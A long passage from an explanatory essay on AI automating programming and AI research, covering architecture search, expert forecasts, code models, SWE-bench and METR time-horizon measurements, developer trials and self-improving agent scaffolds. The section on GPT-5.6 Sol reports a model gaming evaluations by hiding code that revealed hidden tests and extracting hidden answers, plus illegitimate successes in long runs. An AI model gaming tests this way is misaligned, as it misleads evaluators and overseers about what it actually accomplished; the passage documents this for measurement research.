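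This took an enormous amount of computing because every candidate needed its own training run. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 of them, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). The search took two weeks according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, but 28 days according to a 2017 paper that Zoph and Le wrote with two colleagues. A single chip would have needed about 30 to 60 years.

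The best network got 3.65% of the test pictures wrong. A comparable network designed by people, a version of DenseNet, got 3.74% wrong. Another version, which used a technique that the search didn't, got 3.46% wrong. So the search roughly matched the human experts on a small, well-studied problem.

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) sought a network to classify photographs in ImageNet. A full search on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so they used the much smaller CIFAR-10 collection to search for a good "cell", a block of a few operations, and then stacked copies of it to build a larger network. The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days (the paper mistakenly prints this as GPU-hours). The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess. That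 was 1.2 points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation, though it only equalled the best unpublished result. A smaller version for phones was 3.1 points more accurate than human designs of similar size.

NASNet is the better basis for the headline about AI building AI, since for a time a machine-made design led the field on a problem that many experts had worked on. But people still supplied nearly everything else:

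- the task, the labelled photographs and the measure of success
- the controller, the update rule and the software that built and trained the candidates
- the menu of 13 operations, which Zoph and colleagues collected from networks that people had already designed
- the overall layout, including how many cells to stack and where to shrink the image
- the training recipe, including a new technique for preventing overfitting, which the team invented along the way and which improved the results significantly.

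People had also improved the 2016 network by hand. The search's best design had an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le lowered to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to each layer. That reduction of 0.82 percentage points was about nine times the final margin over the comparable DenseNet.

Architecture search automated part of "design" and some of "run" in Epoch AI's six stages. It is closer to tuning a machine with many settings than to inventing one, but it isn't trivial, since experts spent a lot of time on this kind of tuning.

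### Did better networks make better searches?

Architecture search would count as recursive self-improvement only if its products made the next search better. A blog post about Balog and colleagues' *DeepCoder* suggested in passing that learning the design of image classifiers could lead to bootstrapping machine learning systems as programmers bootstrap a compiler. But NASNet could only classify images, so it did not help in the search for its own replacement.

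Zoph and Le's other experiment came closer to a loop. They searched for a new recurrent cell, the repeating unit in networks that process sequences such as text, and found one that predicted text better than the standard cell, the LSTM. The controller was also an LSTM network, so in principle someone could have rebuilt it with the new cell and searched again. Zoph and Le don't describe trying this, and it probably wouldn't have helped much. Nearly all the computation went into training the candidates, so a better controller could help only by reducing the number that needed training.

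The controller turned out not to matter very much. The obvious test is to replace it with random choices from the same menu. Zoph and Le had done this for the recurrent cell and found the controller clearly better. But on the NASNet menu, Zoph and colleagues found random search only slightly worse, and concluded that the menu itself was well constructed.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined random search with early stopping, which drops weak candidates before they are fully trained. They compared it with ENAS, a descendant of Zoph and Le's method that also uses a trained controller but needs much less computation. Random search got 2.85% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong against 2.89% for ENAS, and the two were practically equal at predicting text. DARTS, a newer method that adjusts the architecture gradually instead of sampling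 whole candidates, still beat this form of random search. But when Li and Talwalkar let random candidates share one set of weights, random search achieved the best result of any architecture search up to then on the text task and came close to the leading methods on the pictures.

This undermines the idea that the controller had learned a lot about design. If random picks from a menu of design options do nearly as well as a trained controller's picks, most of the design knowledge is in the menu, which people wrote. Architecture search could still be useful, because random search is also automatic and also found very good networks. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 recent papers from leading conferences that proposed new search methods, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best network from what was presumably a single run,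 so luck may explain some of the claimed differences between methods.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried to do without the menu of human-designed components. Its search started from empty programs and simple operations, changed the programs at random, tested them on small learning problems and kept the best. After enough tries, it produced neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the method used in nearly all modern AI training. When the search started from an existing algorithm, it adapted that algorithm to the task. For example, on tasks where a network would otherwise memorise its data, it produced something like dropout, a standard technique that switches off parts of a network during training.

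AutoML-Zero was the nearest thing from the period to a machine inventing machine learning. It showed that a blind search can find machine-learning methods from almost nothing. But it mostly rediscovered ideas that were years or decades old, on problems small enough that it could test huge numbers of programs. People also chose the operations, the test problems and the measure of success. AutoML-Zero needed less human design than NASNet but was much further from producing anything a laboratory would want to use.

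### What people expected

Most researchers who wrote about automatic programming in these years expected it to matter a great deal eventually but thought the hard parts were a long way off. Gottschlich and colleagues divided the problem into three: working out what the user wants ("intention"), finding a way to do it ("invention"), and keeping the software fast and correct afterwards ("adaptation"). They judged search-based synthesis difficult to scale beyond a dozen or so lines. They named problems the size of those in a college programming course or student competition as an open challenge.

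They also thought data would be an obstacle. There was plenty of material that teaches people to program, such as textbooks, tutorials and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, but they considered most of it unsuitable for data-hungry methods like deep learning. This was their most mistaken expectation. Language models learned to program largely from text and code that people had written for one another, and their programs were no longer limited to a dozen lines.

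Swarat Chaudhuri, one of Bayou's creators, later told Communications of the ACM that neural networks were "definitely not able to do tasks like programming end to end". According to the magazine, PlinyCompute, a system he developed with his colleague Chris Jermaine, was limited to 50 or 60 lines of code. Jermaine said hardly anybody was working on how small pieces of code fit together into large programs, because it seemed so hard. In the software industry, the main use of machine learning was autocompletion, which suggests the next few words as a programmer types.

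Jermaine said the ultimate goal was for professional engineers to no longer write code. An engineer would tell the computer what the software should do, answer its questions, and become "much more of a designer". He and others in the article thought this was decades away. Justin Gottschlich, who led Intel's research on the subject, also thought completely automating software could take decades.

For engineers at some companies, the first of these estimates was far too long. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code, from May 2026, is self-reported, but even half that share would have seemed very unlikely in 2019. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing courses, describes a participant who had designed a course on reading code because she expected students to read far more of it than they wrote. Six months later she doubted that they would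 need to read it either. She had just spent a week having one model write code, a second review it and the first make the corrections, without anyone reading it. This is one person's experience, and it shows that people have started to work this way but not whether the code was good.

Jermaine's prediction about what engineers would do instead was more accurate. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that the work moves from writing code to specifying and evaluating it, because many decisions depend on preferences or information that only particular people have. Brockschmidt had made a related point in the *Communications* article. He said nobody should expect a machine to turn the request "write an operating system" into something like Windows, because the request leaves out most of what the person has in mind. Better models can fill more of these gaps with sensible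 guesses, but they can't find out what someone wants if that person hasn't said or decided it, so I think this prediction has held up best of those from the period.

Billings, McCaskey and colleagues (2017), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, were much bolder. In *Will humans even write code in 2040*, they predicted that machines would write most of their own code by 2040. They thought the main technologies already existed, and cited DeepCoder and automated machine learning among the evidence. In their view, the question for scientists was what to do once machine-written code became common.

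If Anthropic's figure is right, machines there passed the halfway mark about 14 years before that date. One company's figure doesn't settle the matter for software in general, but 2040 now looks late. The forecast turned out better than the evidence for it justified, since nothing about DeepCoder suggested that its successors would soon write whole applications. The same paper predicted that self-driving cars would be common within a couple of years, so its forecast about code may simply have reflected a general optimism about technology.

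Billings and colleagues saw few dangers in this. They suggested that programs might copy themselves to wherever a very large data set was stored, since that could be easier than moving the data. They also expected machines to develop their own programming languages, and said there was no need to fear that people wouldn't understand them. That fear looks more reasonable now. At the 2026 workshop on computing courses, a facilitator suggested that models may eventually keep code in forms that suit models better than people, and recalled telling a model that he would never read a particular codebase.

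The broadest evidence on expectations comes from a survey of machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted everyone who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. One question asked when AI would be able to take a specification and a few examples and write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The median answer from 36 respondents was 8.2 years, or 2024.

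Language models could write quicksort by 2021, so the forecast date was a few years too late. This is debatable because the question assumed a system given only the specification and examples, whereas language models were trained on many copies of quicksort. Either way, the respondents did well by the standards of technological forecasting. However, they were asked about simple algorithms, and their answer doesn't indicate how soon afterward AI would write whole applications.

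Their answers about AI research were very different. The median estimate of how long it would be before the job of an AI researcher could feasibly be automated was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America, which gives dates between 2096 and 2140. No system does the whole job yet, so the forecast hasn't been proven wrong, but AI systems already carry out well-specified experiments, which are a substantial part of the job.

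Even without hindsight, these numbers are also doubtful because the survey's forecasts are inconsistent. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI research is one of those tasks, so it can't take 80 years or more to automate if everything takes 45. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the answer was 122 years. The respondents evidently didn't have one settled view of the future, and only 39% said they had thought a lot or a great deal about the timing of such machines.

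Respondents also assessed the argument for Good's intelligence explosion. Half thought it was probably wrong, 29% thought it was probably right, and the rest put it at about even. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress worldwide over the same period. These probabilities are low but not negligible, and most respondents did not expect machines to be able to do their jobs within their lifetimes.

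## 2021–2026: how far coding models can do engineers' work

Five years after DeepCoder, language models could write ordinary Python functions without a mini-language or a search over building blocks. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. If much of that text is code, the model learns to continue a program. A programmer can then type a function's name and a comment about what it should do, and the model writes the rest of the function.

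Early code models differed in their training data. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), some trained only on code from GitHub, a website where programmers share software, while others also trained on ordinary prose, documentation and discussions. Training datasets soon became much larger. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2 trillion tokens covering 87 programming languages, with 13% of the data in English and Chinese. Code Llama's developers found that, for a given budget, training a general language model further on code worked better than training the same network on code alone, perhaps because requests usually come in English.

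### Many attempts and a way to choose

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's Codex, a relative of the model behind the first GitHub Copilot. The researchers tested it on HumanEval, 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes a function, and the model's code has to pass an average of 7.7 automatic tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because, as *AutoTest* (2024) explains, the GitHub code that models train on already contains solutions to problems from many sources. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model it came from, solved none.

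With 100 attempts per problem, Codex wrote at least one correct program for 70.2% of them. The name for this measure is pass@k, which *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) defines as the proportion of problems where at least one of k programs passes every test. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

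pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

Codex solved only 70% of the problems in 100 attempts at each, because it almost always failed on the rest. If it had had a 28.8% chance per attempt on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them. METR later saw the same pattern in GPT-5.

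Pass@100 also assumes there is a way to pick out the correct program. Chen and colleagues further trained another version of Codex on self-contained functions, and at least one of its 100 attempts was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they kept only the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

AlphaCode, from DeepMind, took this approach much further. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how it tackled problems from programming contests, which come with a few examples of inputs and correct outputs:

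1. The model writes up to a million programs for one problem.
2. A computer runs them on the examples and discards those that fail, about 99% of them.
3. A second model makes up more inputs, and the computer groups together programs that give the same outputs on all of them, since they probably work the same way.
4. The system submits one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

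In simulations of ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with over 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%. This made it roughly as good as the median contestant, on problems that DeepCoder's language mostly couldn't express. But it depended heavily on the examples of correct output that came with each problem, and an engineer asked to improve a checkout page doesn't get those.

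### Training against tests, and agents

Tests can also improve the model. In reinforcement learning against tests, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a computer tests them, and an update rule like the one in Zoph and Le's search for network layouts makes passing solutions more probable. The update weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing solution is pushed up with a weight of 0.75 and each failing one down with a weight of 0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and nothing changes, so the training problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

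A model trained this way can find solutions that no person has written. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. It adds that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The reward also depends on passing the tests, so a model that passes them without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it.

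A coding agent uses tests while it works. Given a bug report, it might search the codebase for the relevant file, write a small program that reproduces the bug, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Unlike AlphaCode, it uses each failure to guide its next attempt. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of a set of real software problems when ordinary software selected the relevant files and the model had to write the fix in one go. The same model solved 12.5% in a scaffold that let it browse, edit and run the code.

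### SWE-bench and its faulty tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks gives the model a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before developers addressed it. The model has to find and change the relevant code in a large codebase. Hidden tests then check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. These tasks are much closer to an engineer's job than those in HumanEval. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of them.

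OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 it had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. It dropped 68% for vague descriptions, unreasonable tests or other faults, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. By November 2025 the best models solved about 80% of these 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found many faults that the screening had missed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a good measure of coding ability and suggested SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. It later audited that set and found many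 faulty tasks there too.

Bad tests lower scores by failing good code, while memorised answers raise them without any skill. The rise from 2% to 80% is far too large for these faults to explain, but a gap of a few points between two leading models near the top of the scale is very weak evidence that one is better.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one engineers apply to each other's work. METR asked maintainers of such projects to review changes by AI agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the maintainers rejected about half, for reasons including poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a human contributor could normally respond to the reviewer's comments and try again.

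### Time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

Once models scored near the top of these benchmarks, researchers needed a scale with a higher ceiling. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, which puts very weak and very strong models on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% time horizons of about 30 seconds of human work for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

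Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 50% and 80% horizons for later models, taken from METR's data file. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column shows the ratio of the two horizons.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5 |
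| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–61 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55 h) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made headlines with a 50% horizon about twice that of any earlier model, but its 80% horizon was barely longer than GPT-5.2's and shorter than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the models on these figures. Still, an employer who wanted to delegate work and usually get correct results would have seen little change between December and February. Mythos Preview improved on both horizons.

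The 50% horizon has doubled about every four months, though the rate depends on which tasks are used to measure it. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% on the new set, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The upward trend is therefore well established, but its pace on the longest tasks is uncertain.

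By spring, there were too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, which is why Mythos Preview's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, had already warned about the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't settle on a number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores such runs:

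| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave those runs out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | not given |

The spread is this wide because the fitted curve depends on a handful of long tasks. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of them and left so few failures on long tasks that the data barely limited how far the curve could extend. Counting cheating runs as failures can also bias the result, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

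METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI supplied some of those scores, and its lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem. For a risk report published in May, METR reviewed runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. An engineering manager has the same difficulty, with fewer people to read the logs. If an agent reports that all the tests pass, somebody still has to check whether it fixed the code or got around the tests.

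### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR released new measurements that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That would continue the earlier trend or slightly exceed it.

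Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, a job its own staff do, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

Critics had long said that this kind of work was missing from the time horizon. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His argument rests partly on limitations that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves, such as that the tasks involve no other people, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. I think he goes too far. A model that can complete a week of well-defined programming is clearly more useful than one that can manage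 only four minutes of it, even if neither can do an engineer's whole job. But METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

A reviewer of METR's original paper, writing on the blog emptysqua.re, suggests asking whether a job has a "test oracle", a reliable way to tell whether the result is right. Much real software work has no such check, but where one exists, the reviewer expects that within five years models will succeed half the time at tasks that take people a month.

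### Trials with working programmers

Unlike benchmarks, which test a model working alone, field studies measure what happens when people use it. Their results vary widely with the work and the people doing it.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had access to GitHub Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took an average of 71 minutes, compared with 161 for the others, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Everyone started with an empty file and had tests to show when they were done, so the task closely resembled a benchmark problem.

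Two years later, METR recruited 16 developers for a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they would have done anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When they used AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

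The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers, and checking and repairing code.

The two results can both be true. A freelancer who has to write a web server from scratch gains a lot from a model trained on thousands of them. A maintainer who already knows where the change should go and how strict the reviewers are has less to gain, and the model in early 2025 had little of that knowledge. The mistaken impression of speed matters for other evidence too, since many claims about AI and productivity rest on asking people how much faster they feel.

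By early 2026 the tools were much better, and METR repeated the trial with more developers. Those who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR didn't trust these estimates because many developers didn't submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. It concluded that AI likely speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but that measuring the speedup would require a different trial design. The 2025 slowdown was real for the developers and tools tested, but it is no longer a good guide to how AI affects experienced developers.

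In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records from inside AI companies to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. He says benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Those estimates extrapolate from a general index of AI ability, because METR had no published time horizons for the newest models. Using the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview narrows the gap with OpenAI's figure to about twelvefold. METR times skilled people who are new to the codebase, and Naam notes that an expert in it might be up to ten times faster. That difference alone could explain most of the twelvefold gap, though this is a rough comparison between different models and tasks. The gap still matters,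 because a company that delegates a task saves the time of the expert who would otherwise have done it.

### Lines, merged changes and products

A change to shared software normally goes through review before someone merges it into the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company under a "2x mandate". The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

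He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written changes took about 22% longer from start to merge. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of review, which suggests that the delay came more from overloaded reviewers than from worse code. The company kept up by sending more changes through AI review and automatic approval. These figures don't measure whether more faults got through as a result.

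In open-source projects, people often merge AI-assisted changes quickly and with little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review, and that 67.5% of them came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Those contributors got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The study found the reverse for changes written by people alone. Some of these changes may have been trivial, so the lack of review isn't always a fault. Still, a count of merged changes partly reflects how carefully a project checks them.

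Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

A large gain in the speed of writing code can produce only a small gain in finished software. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time between an idea and a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing problems that real users run into. If AI makes writing code five times faster, the total time falls to 0.3/5 + 0.7, or 76% of the original, and the team can make about 32% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the gain would be only 43%. The 30% share is an assumption, so the match with the study's figure is a coincidence, but any later stage that AI doesn't speed up would limit the gain in a similar way.

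The counts also measure different things. The number of lines written can rise because the code is longer than it needs to be, or because developers try three versions and discard two. The number of releases can rise without demand for the software, which may be why downloads didn't rise too, though users also need time to find new software.

The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, shows how a count of lines can greatly exaggerate what users gain from new code. Bun was originally written in the language Zig, and porting it to the language Rust meant rewriting a large codebase. Few large jobs suit coding agents as well, because the old program defines what the new one should do and its tests can check the result. A port can produce a huge number of new lines and merged changes, but users end up with a program that is supposed to behave as it did before. The change may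 still be worthwhile, since Rust prevents many memory errors.

### Which parts of an engineer's job models do

Today's models can do small, well-specified jobs largely by themselves, such as writing functions, scripts and tests, fixing simple bugs, and translating code between programming languages. Someone can check this work quickly by running the code. The models can also monitor running software. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without human help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs.

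Models also do longer pieces of engineering, but people have to be ready to step in. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, since agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, but they still failed most of the longer tasks without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so reviewers have to check it carefully.

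Programming is no longer an obvious strength among these tasks. TechRadar gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and only 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI puts the rate at 25% for code that serves models to users. These rates may not account for differences in difficulty, since a status summary is probably easier to get right than a change to a large system that must run fast and never fail. Still, they suggest that general coding skill is not enough when the code depends on many other parts.

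People still do most of the work of deciding what to build, planning how to test an idea, and judging whether a working program is good enough to maintain for years. OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement, software quality and experiment planning. People also still have to talk to users to find out what they need.

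## 2023–2026: experiments in which programs improve AI agents and training code

Once language models could write useful code, researchers began trying to use them to improve the code that AI systems run on. In some experiments, an agent rewrote a scaffold, in a few cases its own. In others, a program sped up the code that trains a model. Software proposed and tested each change, then kept or discarded it, without a person approving every step. Of the public experiments, these come closest to a complete cycle of AI improving AI.

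### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that they wrote by hand. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

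Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by the average quality of the programs it produces on a test problem. In the main test, a program had to label new ten-bit strings by whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions was odd or even, using labelled examples, some of which were wrong. With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

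Average scores rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One of the better improvers also beat the original on five other problems, but by very different amounts. It scored 75.1% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average scores fell as the rounds went on, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. So the loop needed a model that was already good enough to improve the improver. This is a very small-scale example of the condition on k from the theory of intelligence explosions.

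Every candidate improver has to run on the test problems, so the number of model calls grows with the number of candidates. If scoring one candidate takes 20 calls and each round has ten candidates, scoring alone takes 200 calls per round. Zelikman and colleagues didn't think the resulting scaffolds were better than those built by experts, and they declined to call the method full recursive self-improvement because GPT-4 itself never changed.

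The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the idea to a coding agent that works on real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a benchmark. The first agent was deliberately simple, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. A cycle on SWE-bench goes as follows:

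1. **Choose a parent.** An archive holds every working agent so far. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version of the rule, each agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three children gets a weight of 10, and one that solves 30% and has none gets 30, so the program is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.
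2. **Propose a change.** The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and describes one feature that would help, such as a tool that replaces a particular piece of text instead of the whole file.
3. **Write it.** The parent receives that description as a programming task and implements the feature in its own code. The result is the child.
4. **Test the child.** It first attempts ten tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and is among the best two in the archive, it gets another 140.
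5. **Keep or discard it.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The run lasted 80 cycles and about two weeks. Roughly half of the children could still edit code, and the best one solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also tried versions with parts of the method removed, and repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages:

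| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The table's first and third rows give the best available evidence that self-improvement in this narrow sense is real. When a fixed agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score rose 19 points. Letting the improved agents make the changes added 11 more, for a total gain of 30. A single run can mislead, but three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with the ten-point gap in the table.

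The size of the gain is less certain. The Polyglot figures in the table come from the same 50 tasks the program used to pick its best agent, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. On the whole benchmark, the first agent solved 14.2% of tasks and the best agent solved 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the 50 tasks. Some of the new agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them, so part of the improvement may come from using more computation per task.

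The improvements carried over to some new settings better than others. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the first agent with the same model. But the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini barely outscored the first agent when both used other models. It scored 33.3% against 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its changes may have mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

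The method also assumes that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is better at improving agents. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption because, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

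### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs for a problem that the user poses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts: a language model that writes variations on the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, that scores them. This process does not change AlphaEvolve's own models or search procedure.

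Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one component of the software for training its Gemini models about 23% faster, and that this shortened training by about 1%. The two figures imply how much of the training time the component took up. A component that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If its share of the total was s, then

s × 0.187 = 0.01, so s ≈ 0.053

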